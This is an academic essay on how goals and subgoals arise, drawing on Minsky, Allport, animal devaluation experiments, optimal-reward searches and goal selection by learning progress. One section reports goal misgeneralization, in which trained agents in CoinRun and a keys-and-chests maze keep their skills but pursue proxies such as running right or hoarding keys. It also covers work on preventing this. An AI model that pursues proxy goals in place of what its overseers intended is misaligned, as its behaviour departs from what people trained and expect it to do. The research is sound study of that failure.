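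Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the present situation and action, can't express some tasks. Suppose Carol's mother wants her to spend one of two afternoons on mud and the other on drawing, in either order. Mud earns *a* on Monday and *c* on Tuesday, while drawing earns *b* on Monday and *d* on Tuesday. The two acceptable plans earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if Tuesday's situation includes a record of what Carol did on Monday.

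Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward function of this kind can represent someone's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Among other things, the person must be able to rank any two prospects, and the rankings must not contain cycles. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that all goals meet these conditions. People may be unable to rank happiness against justice, for example, and some reasonable attitudes to risk violate the axioms. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, therefore treat reward as one possible language for goals, in which different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences.

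Settling whether the reward hypothesis is true wouldn't explain where goals come from. The theorems take someone's goals or preferences as given and establish whether a reward function can match them. Abel and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, who first decides what she wants a learner called Bob to do, and then looks for a reward function that will get him to do it. Their results are about her search, not about how she came to want what she wants. If reward can represent every goal, then some reward function represents Carol's wish to play with mud, but we still don't know how she came to have that wish. We would also still need to explain where her mother got the plan for the two afternoons, even if the usual kind of reward can't represent it.

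## Whether a subgoal can become a goal in its own right

People often go on wanting something after their original reason for wanting it has gone. For example, a man may go to sea to earn a living, later become a wealthy banker, and still long for the sea. If he once valued the sea only for his wages and now values it for itself, then success at an old goal has given him a new top-level goal. In that case, the strong reading of Minsky's claim is false.

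Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, used the sailor to argue against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts or infant needs. He agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but thought they then stop depending on those earlier motives, much as a tree no longer lives off its seed.

Most of his examples come from everyday life. A miser who learned thrift in hard times keeps hoarding after he becomes rich. A student takes a course because the college requires it and develops a lifelong interest in the subject. A woman looks after an unwanted baby because she fears what the neighbours will say, then comes to love him. Years later, she stays loyal to him even though he is a criminal and the neighbours blame her for indulging him.

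Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a task when hungry often kept performing it when full. In another, Willard Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and they scratched to get it off. A month after he started, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still scratching far more than usual.

William McDougall, who traced motives to instincts, had already raised an objection to this kind of theory. If a means can turn into a motive, our best-practised skills should motivate us most, yet hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport replied that only unfinished skills can become motives. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, but only until it becomes easy. People can pursue art, science and love all their lives because these are never finished.

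This answers McDougall, but it also gives his side a new argument. If unfinished skills attract everyone, people may be born with a wish to master things, and the musician would then play the violin to satisfy that wish. Allport thought he could explain the facts without such a basic need, but his examples don't rule one out. They also don't rule out that the original motive persists, since the rich miser may still be afraid of poverty.

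### How values could drift

Minsky's 1961 design suggests how a machine could end up like the miser. Minsky warned that the machine's values might drift because the device U can learn from rewards it produces itself.

Suppose U rewards Carol for looking at her spoon, this reward has reached 0.9, and U moves it halfway towards whatever reward comes next. If Carol keeps looking at the spoon, each look is followed by another reward of 0.9, so the reward for looking stays at 0.9 even if she never fills another cup. If someone gives her a sweet worth 2 after one of these looks, the reward for looking rises to 1.45 and stays there. The discount in temporal-difference learning would gradually shrink it, but U as described here has no discount.

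Minsky also argued that replacing an early generalisation can take a great deal of work, because the learner has built on it and may even have stored memories in terms of it. He concluded that a machine's early training had to be chosen carefully. A subgoal that supports many other skills might likewise survive because it is hard to replace, whether or not the learner has come to want it for its own sake.

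### Three explanations and three tests

Suppose Carol still reaches for the spoon after a summer of mud cakes, although full cups no longer please her. Reaching may be a habit, set off by the sight of mud without any thought of the result. She may still treat the spoon as a step towards something good because she hasn't yet corrected its stored value. Or having the spoon may have become a top-level goal. We can try to tell these apart by making her dislike full cups, by making sure the spoon never fills one, or by making her choose between the spoon and a full cup when she wants both.

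| | She comes to dislike full cups | The spoon never fills a cup again | She must choose between the spoon and a full cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still reaches for it in the usual place | Reaching fades slowly | May grab it if it is in front of her, but won't go to new trouble to get it |
| Uncorrected stored value | Stops once she has learned how unpleasant a full cup now is | Loses interest as she learns | Chooses it only until she learns that it costs her the cup |
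| New top-level goal | Still wants it | Still wants it | May give up the cup, knowing what she is losing |

The reward may have to be withheld for a long time, because a stored value can decline very slowly, as it may have done in the capuchins that kept offering worthless tokens. The choice between spoon and cup is the most informative of the three tests if Carol understands it. Even then, she might want the spoon for some other purpose.

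### Spoiling the food

Psychologists have mostly used the test in which the outcome loses its value. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill.

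The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it produced no food, so they couldn't learn during the test that it led to something they now disliked. Rats with an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing pressed less than the others, whether the two foods had come on separate days or alternated within a session. The rats had evidently been pressing to get that particular food, so pressing the lever was still only a means to it.

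With more training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse if offered it. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce such a habit. But when rats could earn food only during 30-second tones, and only during about half of them, they were still sensitive to the food's value after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. They did form a habit when they could earn food during every tone. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to their actions once they can predict the result.

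A rat with such a habit doesn't seem to want to press the lever for its own sake. The habit weakens when the rat is moved to a different box, and unexpected rewards can make the rat sensitive to the food's value again. If pressing had become a goal, the rat would have no obvious reason to want it less in another box.

People are harder to test. In earlier experiments, participants learned to press keys for snacks, ate one snack until they were full, and then could press again. Many kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, which some researchers took as a sign of habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They trained 107 students for one day or three with money as the reward, and then made one of the two outcomes cost money. Most of the students adjusted,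 and those with three days of training showed no more sign of habit than those with one. Apparent habits were more common among students who had misunderstood the change. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed two of the snack experiments, they found that apparent habits were more common where eating the snack had reduced its appeal less.

Allport's examples have the same problem. When someone persists, an observer has to check that the old reward has lost its value for that person, and Allport had no such check for his sailor or his miser.

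### Learning what an outcome is worth

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine argued in *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994) that hunger and thirst don't directly change how much an animal values the result of its actions. The animal has to experience the result in its new state, a process they called incentive learning. Until then, it may not know that the result has lost its appeal.

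Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. The lever produced no pellets during the test. Rats that had previously eaten the pellets while not hungry pressed less than hungry rats, but the others pressed as much as hungry rats did.

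The effect also works in the other direction. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained 28 rats to press for a flavoured drink when they were not thirsty. Half had previously tried the drink when thirsty and half when not. In the test, thirst made the rats press more only if they had tried the drink when thirsty. In a second experiment, with two levers that had produced different drinks, thirsty rats favoured the lever for the drink they had tried when thirsty.

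At least some behaviour that looks independent of its original goal still depends on a stored value, but one that takes more experience to correct. After extra training, incentive learning seemed to stop working in rats, as eating the pellets when they weren't hungry no longer reduced their pressing. This looks like a habit, but Dickinson and colleagues traced it to the many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry, not to the amount of pressing. When they gave the rats more pellets to eat without hunger, the rats pressed less.

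A sequence of actions is closer to Carol's case. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to get sugar water by performing two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They made eight rats ill straight after a session with the sugar water and another eight after a six-hour delay, which was too long for the illness to put them off the drink. The next day, the rats made ill straight after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as much.

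In another experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill straight away, then let half of them taste the sugar water again and gave the other half only water. The rats that tasted the sugar water again performed the first action less than the others did. Tasting it again made no difference to the second action. The researchers concluded that the action nearest the reward responds directly to a change in the reward's value, while an earlier action depends on what the animal has learned from experiencing the reward.

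Robert Rescorla found that rats could perform an action less often without tasting the spoiled food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food, as their own rats had in earlier studies. Pressing the lever or pulling the chain was therefore the last step before the food, where Balleine and colleagues would expect spoiling the food to have an immediate effect.

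These results show that an animal can learn from experience how much an outcome is worth, as well as how to get it. For example, a thirsty rat that tries a drink and then works harder for it has learned to want the drink more. But we can explain all of these results without assuming that the rat values lever pressing for its own sake.

### Whether experience can teach ends

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people learn what to want much as they learn anything else. He used the term "end-in-view" for a foreseen result that guides what someone is doing. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he borrowed Charles Lamb's story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down a house whenever they want more. Dewey argued that this is absurd because we can't value an end separately from the means to it. Finding out what we must give up to reach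 an end, and what else it leads to, is part of finding out whether it is worth having.

The villagers could certainly learn to stop wanting pork if getting it meant burning down their houses, but they would be comparing it with houses, which they already wanted. Dewey didn't think such comparisons had to rest on a fixed final end, since people can revise any of their ends in light of the others. That seems right, but it explains how people adjust their ends, not how they first came to have any. Dewey traced the origins of ends to impulses and habits.

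In *Practical Induction*, the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that we can acquire new ends more directly. He holds that pleasant and unpleasant experiences lead us to judge whether particular things were worth doing, and that we generalise from these judgements. Suppose Carol helps her mother dig a flower bed because she has been promised a biscuit. She enjoys the digging, enjoys it again the next weekend, and concludes that digging is worth doing even without a biscuit.

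One could object that Carol wanted pleasure all along and has just found another way to get it. Digging would then be a subgoal of pleasure, as using the spoon was a subgoal of filling the cup. Millgram answers that pleasure is a guide and not a goal. Similarly, a cook uses a thermometer to tell whether the meat is done, but doesn't cook to get a high reading.

Carol's behaviour may not settle which of them is right. If digging becomes unpleasant and she gives it up, she may have lost a source of pleasure, or she may have learned that digging isn't worth doing. Offering her a pill that gives her the same pleasure without the digging would be a better test. If pleasure is her only goal, she should be just as willing to take the pill. If she would rather dig, that counts in Millgram's favour, unless she expects something else from digging, such as her mother's company.

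Even if pleasure is only a guide, it sorts Carol's experiences into good and bad, and she didn't learn that way of sorting them from digging. So Millgram's account still needs a prior standard. It conflicts with the argument about success at a different step, the claim that any test for success embodies a goal. If Carol can use pleasure as a test without wanting pleasure, she can acquire from experience a top-level goal that serves no older goal. The strong reading would then be wrong, but the weak reading would hold, because we would still need to explain why she enjoys digging.

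### The coin and the keys

In reinforcement learning experiments, researchers know exactly what earned reward, so they can check whether a trained program pursues it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, beside a wall.

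The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a program keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

The program had two parts, a policy and an estimator of each situation's value, and they had learned different things. The estimated value was highest beside the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the program ran straight through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. So the program wasn't simply acting on its value estimates.

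Another of their games is closer to Allport's idea of a means that becomes an end. The program moved through a maze, picking up keys and using them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was worth having. When the researchers put in twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed, in the corner of the screen, how many it was carrying.

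Collecting extra keys delayed the reward from the chests, which made it worth less. If a chest is 5 steps away and each step reduces the value of its reward by 1 per cent, going straight to it is worth about 0.95, but first taking 20 steps to collect unneeded keys lowers that to about 0.78.

This was more than a habit of making certain movements, because the program found keys in mazes it had never seen. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate how likely it is that a path came from something pursuing a goal rather than from a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, a policy that headed for the place where its target used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed. A policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else had a probability of about 7 per cent. The calculation depends on which goals and rules the researcher considers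 likely beforehand, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The results with the keys don't show that a lasting goal had formed, because the program did no learning during the test. With further training on mazes full of spare keys, it might have stopped collecting them.

Later work examined how much corrective experience a program needs during training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in it.

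Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that such small amounts aren't always enough. In one of their mazes, a simulated mouse earned reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10 per cent of the levels. The figure was also about 10 per cent in their version of the keys game. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

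They also proved why rare exceptions may not help. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only one training level in 1,000 separates the two goals, a program that always pursues the wrong one loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score could therefore end with that program.

The proposed remedy is to train more on levels where the program falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the program is ignoring the cheese, these tend to be levels where the cheese has moved. This worked in the corner maze when only 1 per cent of the original levels had moved cheese. When given the exact best possible scores, the most flexible version of the method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. When it had to estimate those scores from the program's own play, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys game,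 because the program rarely got a high score there by chance.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests a different safeguard for programs that propose their own targets. A separate part of the program assesses each target and can reject a bad one before the program pursues it. That part also has to learn which targets are worth pursuing, so it can make mistakes too.

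### What decides which subgoal takes over

In the original CoinRun levels, heading for the coin, heading for the wall and running right all led to the same 10 points, so the score did not favour any one of them. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its rewards had fitted "yellow" and "line" equally well, so something other than the rewards must have made colour matter more.

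They suggest that programs tend to pick up whatever is easier to learn, which depends partly on the design of the network. Things that turn up more often than the reward, as keys did, also have an advantage. Allport's explanation for people was that they stay motivated to continue activities they haven't finished. None of these explanations of why one candidate becomes the goal depends on its having led to more success.

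Success and failure limit the candidates. Running left never led to a coin, so training did not reinforce it. Exceptions can limit them further. If the coin is elsewhere in 2 per cent of levels and a program that always runs right misses it there, its average score drops from 10 to 9.8, and training has an error to correct. But if a sailor's wages came with the sea, the company of the crew and distance from home on every voyage, his pay could not have determined which of these he would miss as a banker.

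The program with the keys is still an imperfect counterexample to Minsky. His claim concerns success at goals the learner already has. Opening chests was the researchers' goal, and the experiment doesn't show that the program ever had it too. To match Allport's sailor, the program would first have had to adopt the goal of opening chests, collect keys for that purpose, and then keep collecting them after learning that it had enough.

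## Reward functions and goals chosen by a higher criterion

In the keys game, the researchers decided that opening chests would earn reward, but nobody decides what is rewarding for an animal or a child. One proposal is that natural selection shapes reward functions by favouring animals whose reward functions lead them to survive and reproduce. Another is that a learner can choose its own goals by some standard, such as how fast it is getting better at them. Both proposals use a higher criterion to explain where reward functions or goals come from.

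### Searching for the best reward function

In 2009, Singh and colleagues proposed a framework for studying where rewards come from. It needs a fitness function, F, that scores a whole lifetime, a set of candidate reward functions, and a learner that is given its reward but not its fitness. The search then runs as follows.

1. Give one of the candidate reward functions to a new learner in a randomly chosen environment.
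2. Let the learner live out its life, learning to earn as much of this reward as it can.
3. Score the life with F.
4. Repeat this in many environments, average the scores, and go on to the next candidate.

The optimal reward function is the candidate with the highest average score. One candidate uses fitness itself as the reward. If fitness is the number of offspring, it gives 1 for each birth and 0 for everything else. The optimal reward function must score at least as high on average as this fitness-based reward, since both are candidates. In the experiments it scored higher, even though fitness may seem the obvious reward to choose.

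In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step it wasn't hungry, and eating prevented hunger for only one step. Drinking didn't itself raise fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but the corners differed between environments.

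Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but some reward functions penalised it so heavily that the agent didn't eat often enough.

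An agent rewarded only for eating could also learn to drink, because the value of food would spread back to water much as the value of a full cup spread back to Carol's spoon. But every new agent would have to learn this from scratch. Water is useful in all the environments, so a built-in penalty for thirst saves each agent that work. The agent still has to learn where the water is, because that varies.

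For an agent rewarded only for eating, drinking would be a subgoal. With the best reward function, thirst lowers the agent's reward whether or not it later eats. So the search has turned something that is only a means to fitness into a direct source of reward.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with an evolutionary one. Over many generations, it selected the small reward-computing programs whose agents ate most and produced variants of them. This search found a better reward function for the same task than the exhaustive search had, partly because the programs weren't restricted to a short list of numbers. When Niekum added random numbers to the programs' inputs, the search produced programs that ignored them, and it slowed down relatively little.

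### Rewards for play and exploration

The best reward function can also favour behaviour that looks like play. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent got its food from two boxes. A closed box always contained food, but once the agent opened it, the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the next step. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. In one version, though, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life.

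The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. In the version where food appeared late, the best one gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it had just opened a box and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box earned it 0.04 more than not opening one, even when the box was empty. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and was ready to eat efficiently as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

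The departure from fitness was larger in a second experiment. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps in a grid of three corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. It couldn't see the worm until it reached it. After it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The candidate reward functions had the form

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

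where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards the bird for doing something it hasn't done lately.

| Reward function | a | b | Worms eaten per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

Under the best reward function, an action the bird last took ten steps ago earned 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, six times the reward for eating. Yet this bird ate nearly 400 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating.

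The bird with the fitness reward did so badly because its model of the world was wrong. It planned as if worms might reappear where it had found them before, but a new worm never appears where the last one was, so the bird got stuck. Rewarding novelty kept it moving despite this flaw. The potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues couldn't have helped in the same way, because they don't change which policy is best, and the best policy under the bird's faulty model was the one that kept it stuck. With an accurate model and enough time to learn, a learner could do well with fitness as its only reward. The best reward function therefore depends on the learner's limitations as well as on what fitness requires.

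These results show which reward functions selection would favour under certain conditions, but not that animals' reward functions came about this way. The researchers chose what counted as fitness, and the search could find a reward for novelty only because they had included novelty in the formula.

There is separate evidence that animals find exploration rewarding. Singh and colleagues describe studies in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Exploration probably doesn't get its value from a learned connection with food, because children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn one. Learned value also fades unless the original reward keeps following, and the appeal of exploring doesn't fade. Some of the lifelong interests that Allport gives as examples of means that became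 ends may therefore have begun as inborn curiosity.

These experiments used a score to pick the best reward functions. Nature has no such score, and neither did the simulation in Ackley and Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Its creatures lived among plants and predators. Each inherited one network that chose its movements and another that rated its situation. The rating network stayed the same for life, and any rise in its rating served as a reward that trained the movement network. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, and those that starved or got eaten didn't. Useful ratings could therefore spread without anyone measuring how useful they were. Singh and colleagues point out that the evolved ratings were closer to stored values than to basic rewards, but the same process could select either.

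### Set points and the reward paradox

Evolution may have built in something more general than a list of rewarding things. A standard learning program receives its reward through a separate channel, like the score in a video game. An animal has only its senses, so it needs some basis for working out what an apple or a hug is worth. Juechems and Summerfield call this problem the reward paradox.

Their answer, that reward is progress towards a set point, builds on a 2014 model of bodily needs by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin. The model explains why each further drink is less rewarding. For someone who is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water, the first unit of water gives a reward of about 0.93, as before, but the second gives only 0.82 and the third 0.41. A fourth gives −0.41 because it takes her past the set point.

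The model also explains why people don't usually make themselves thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. If someone with no other needs eats enough salt to put her 3 units short of water, she gets a reward of −3. Drinking then gives her a reward of 3, but it comes one step later, so a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its value to 2.7. Overall, she is 0.3 worse off than if she had not eaten the salt.

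The model doesn't cover everything animals find rewarding. They keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and they drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no food value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things just because they like them.

Hamidi and Deacon raise another difficulty in their reply to the "three dogmas" paper by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan. They dispute one of the dogmas, the reward hypothesis, arguing that bodily needs work more like limits, because too much heat or too little water kills. Suppose an animal can feed in an exposed place, with 10 units of food a day and a 2 per cent risk of death, or in a sheltered one, with 2 units and no risk. If it can accept an average risk of 1 per cent, it should use the exposed place half the time. But a reward that subtracts a fixed amount for each percentage point of risk can't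 single out this mixture. If the amount is below 4 units of food, the exposed place is always better, and if it is above 4, the sheltered place is. At exactly 4, every mixture is equally good.

Even if Juechems and Summerfield are right about the form that needs take, we still have to explain where the set points come from. They can safely say that the set points for temperature and water are innate, but this is much less plausible for their other examples. Some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful. We can call that amount a set point, but it isn't innate.

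Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, make a similar point about evolution in general. They think evolution probably gave people the machinery that regulates reward, but works too slowly to explain the variety of things people find rewarding, such as finishing a sudoku. If so, people must have some way of choosing particular goals during their lives.

### Choosing goals by progress

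A program that chooses its own goals needs a reward function that can change with the goal. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the reward is

R(s, g) = 1 if the situation s is the goal g, and 0 otherwise

and the policy takes both the situation and the goal as inputs. If Carol's goal is a full cup, only a full cup earns reward. If she switches to building a mud castle, the full cup earns nothing. She can practise any goal she can describe, but this doesn't determine which one she should practise.

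Choosing the goal with the highest value would be a poor rule because, as Gershman notes, the learner would keep picking whatever goal was nearest and easiest. Choosing the goal at which it fails most would be no better, since the learner could spend all its time on an impossible goal.

A common solution is to choose the goal on which the learner is making the most progress. Suppose that over the past week Carol's success rate stayed at 95 per cent for filling cups and at 0 for juggling, but rose from 40 to 60 per cent for building castles. She is making progress only on castles, so she should keep building them. Once she has mastered them, she will stop improving and switch to another goal.

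In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues tested whether people choose goals this way. They suspected that people also notice progress that doesn't show in their results. For example, someone trying combinations on a lock fails every time until the last, but each failure leaves fewer combinations to try.

In an online game designed by Molinaro and colleagues, 175 undergraduates played alchemists who could learn to make six potions. After 12 practice rounds, they chose a potion in each of 144 rounds, picked ingredients, and saw whether the flask filled. They got no other reward for succeeding. Some potions needed two ingredients in the right order, which gave 12 possibilities, and others needed four, which gave 24. A player who has tried 18 of the 24 without success has made no progress by the usual measure,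 but the researchers' measure, the share of possibilities left to try, has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

They compared five models of how players chose their potions. On average, 63 per cent of the credit for explaining a player's choices went to a model that combined this hidden progress with the success rate. Another 22 per cent went to a version that also took account of how the recipes were related, and 12 per cent to a model with the usual measure of progress. Players tended to pick potions they had not yet mastered but were close to working out, and many stayed with one potion until they had solved it. A small group of eight instead mostly kept making the few potions they were already good at.

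This is good evidence that people can use more than their past results when they choose what to work on. But the game suited the new measure because players could count the remaining possibilities, which people can rarely do when learning the violin. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that players chose from a fixed set of goals, whereas people often invent their own. A player who wanted to learn every potion would have good reason to finish the ones she had nearly solved, and each potion would then be a subgoal. So the experiment is evidence of how people choose among the goals they are offered, but it doesn't show that any of these goals was top-level.

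### Expected prediction error

Gershman proposes a criterion that a learner could calculate with the machinery of temporal-difference learning. It would choose the goal with the largest expected total of future prediction errors, with later errors discounted. If the learner's estimates stay fixed while it adds up the errors, nearly all the terms cancel, as they did for potential-based rewards, and what remains is

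U = V − V̂

Here V is the value the learner would actually get by pursuing the goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that value. The table shows how Carol would rate four goals.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a mud castle, which is new to her | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Filling a cup, which she has mastered | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Walking up a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catching a bird, which she thinks is easy | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

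The castle and the cup have the same value, but only the castle can still surprise her. If each castle moves her estimate halfway to the true value, U falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0.125, and to about 0.004 after seven castles. When she has mastered castles and her estimate is right, U reaches 0 and she will choose something else, even though castles are still worth 0.8.

This criterion differs from those that reward any surprise, which can attract a learner to nasty surprises as well as pleasant ones. It is also hard to cheat. A learner that could choose its own reward function might make everything rewarding, but it would soon come to expect this and U would be 0. Gershman also allows a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, so a mastered goal keeps some appeal. With α at 0.2, Carol would rate the cup at 0.16 and the new castle at 0.56.

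One problem is that Carol doesn't know V. If she knew that castles were worth 0.8, she would have no reason to keep estimating 0.3. To use the criterion, she must predict that she will be pleasantly surprised without yet knowing how far off her estimate is. She might do this from experience with similar goals, if her first attempts at new kinds of building have usually gone better than she expected. Gershman mentions an existing algorithm that learns to predict its own errors for each action, but acknowledges that the proposal isn't yet a practical method for choosing goals.

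Gershman cites several findings that fit. In a gambling task, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on recent prediction errors. People also tend to prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. Other cases fit only with an added assumption. Pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave it, provided coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman explains this by supposing that the pigeons underestimated the option's value, and he explains people's avoidance of medical tests by supposing that they are too optimistic. Without a separate measure of what the animal or person expected, the theory could account for either choice.

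An experiment with children seems closer to the choice of goals. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) brought four- and five-year-olds into a room with pencils attached to the wall, some within easy reach and others high enough that the children had to jump. Most children took an easy pencil when an adult told them to get one, but they mostly jumped for a high one when the adult suggested playing a game to get it. In a similar experiment, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to fetch the stickers all walked straight to the box, while most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

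If the goal was to have a pencil, jumping was a waste of effort. Molinaro and Collins argue that it makes sense once we allow for the children's own goals. Gershman adds that jumping has a less certain result than reaching out a hand, so a child can learn more from it. In his terms, U would be about 0 for the easy pencil and could be well above 0 for the high one. To check this, we would need to know how well each child expected to jump. The children may have enjoyed jumping, or have thought that picking up the nearest pencil wouldn't count as a game. The idea of playing also came from the adult. The experiment shows that young children readily take up a goal with no practical use, but not why they choose it.

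### Whether natural selection ends the regress

The argument that success presupposes a goal also applies to learning progress and to U. Each is a test of which goals are better, and the learner doesn't acquire the test by using it. Gershman prefers U partly because it leads a learner to master many goals efficiently, but he, not the learner, decided that this mattered. Hamidi and Deacon complain that adding curiosity to a machine's objectives will "merely replace one human-designed objective with another".

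Molinaro and Collins recognise much the same circularity as Juechems and Summerfield, in which a person's goals affect the values she uses to choose her goals. They suggest that it could help explain habits and addiction. It might well explain why a goal persists once someone has it, but it can't explain how the circle started.

For people and animals, natural selection could supply the starting point. The bird in the corridors did best with a large reward for actions it hadn't taken recently, and selection might favour a taste for progress in the same way. Carol would then build castles because she is getting better at it, and she would enjoy getting better because a similar taste helped her ancestors survive. This explanation doesn't require survival to be worthwhile by some further standard, because only creatures that reproduce leave descendants, whether or not that counts as success.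 Natural selection has no goal, so it can end the regress. The fitness function in the experiments is the researchers' summary of this process, and selection in nature doesn't need one.

Hamidi and Deacon disagree, writing that appealing to evolution "only passes the explanatory burden one level deeper". Reward depends on set points, set points depend on evolution, and evolution depends on things that already maintain and copy themselves. They look for the end of this chain in chemistry. In their example, one process makes catalysts, which speed up chemical reactions, and another assembles molecules into a container. Either process would soon run down by itself. But if the catalysts also produce the material for the container, and the container keeps the catalysts together, the two processes can preserve and repair each other. Hamidi and Deacon regard such a unit as a minimal agent because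 it can succeed or fail at keeping itself going.

How natural selection became possible is a real question about the origin of life, but it leads to a different regress. In the argument about success and failure, a learner needs a standard for judging success, and then an earlier standard for choosing that one. Natural selection ends that regress without a further standard. The question about its origin concerns causes, and any explanation of a historical event can lead back to earlier causes.

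Hamidi and Deacon also consider whether something like natural selection could happen inside one brain. On a theory they discuss, patterns of neural activity make varied copies of themselves, and some spread more than others. They suggest that these patterns could include reward functions, so a person could acquire new ones within a lifetime, which would count against the strong reading of Minsky's claim. But in the simulation they describe, patterns spread according to how well they solved a problem that the researchers had set. If a brain also needs such a measure, we would still have to explain where it comes from. If patterns spread for some other reason, such as being easy to copy, the regress would end, but there would be no reason to expect the resulting goals to be good for the person.

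### How long the chosen goals last

The two proposals produce different kinds of goals. An evolved reward doesn't depend on the learner's own fitness. If food never came, the agent with the boxes would still earn more reward for opening a box than for doing nothing. Similarly, people like sweet things even when more sugar will only harm them. Such goals pass the rough test for a top-level goal, because the animal keeps pursuing them even when they serve no other goal.

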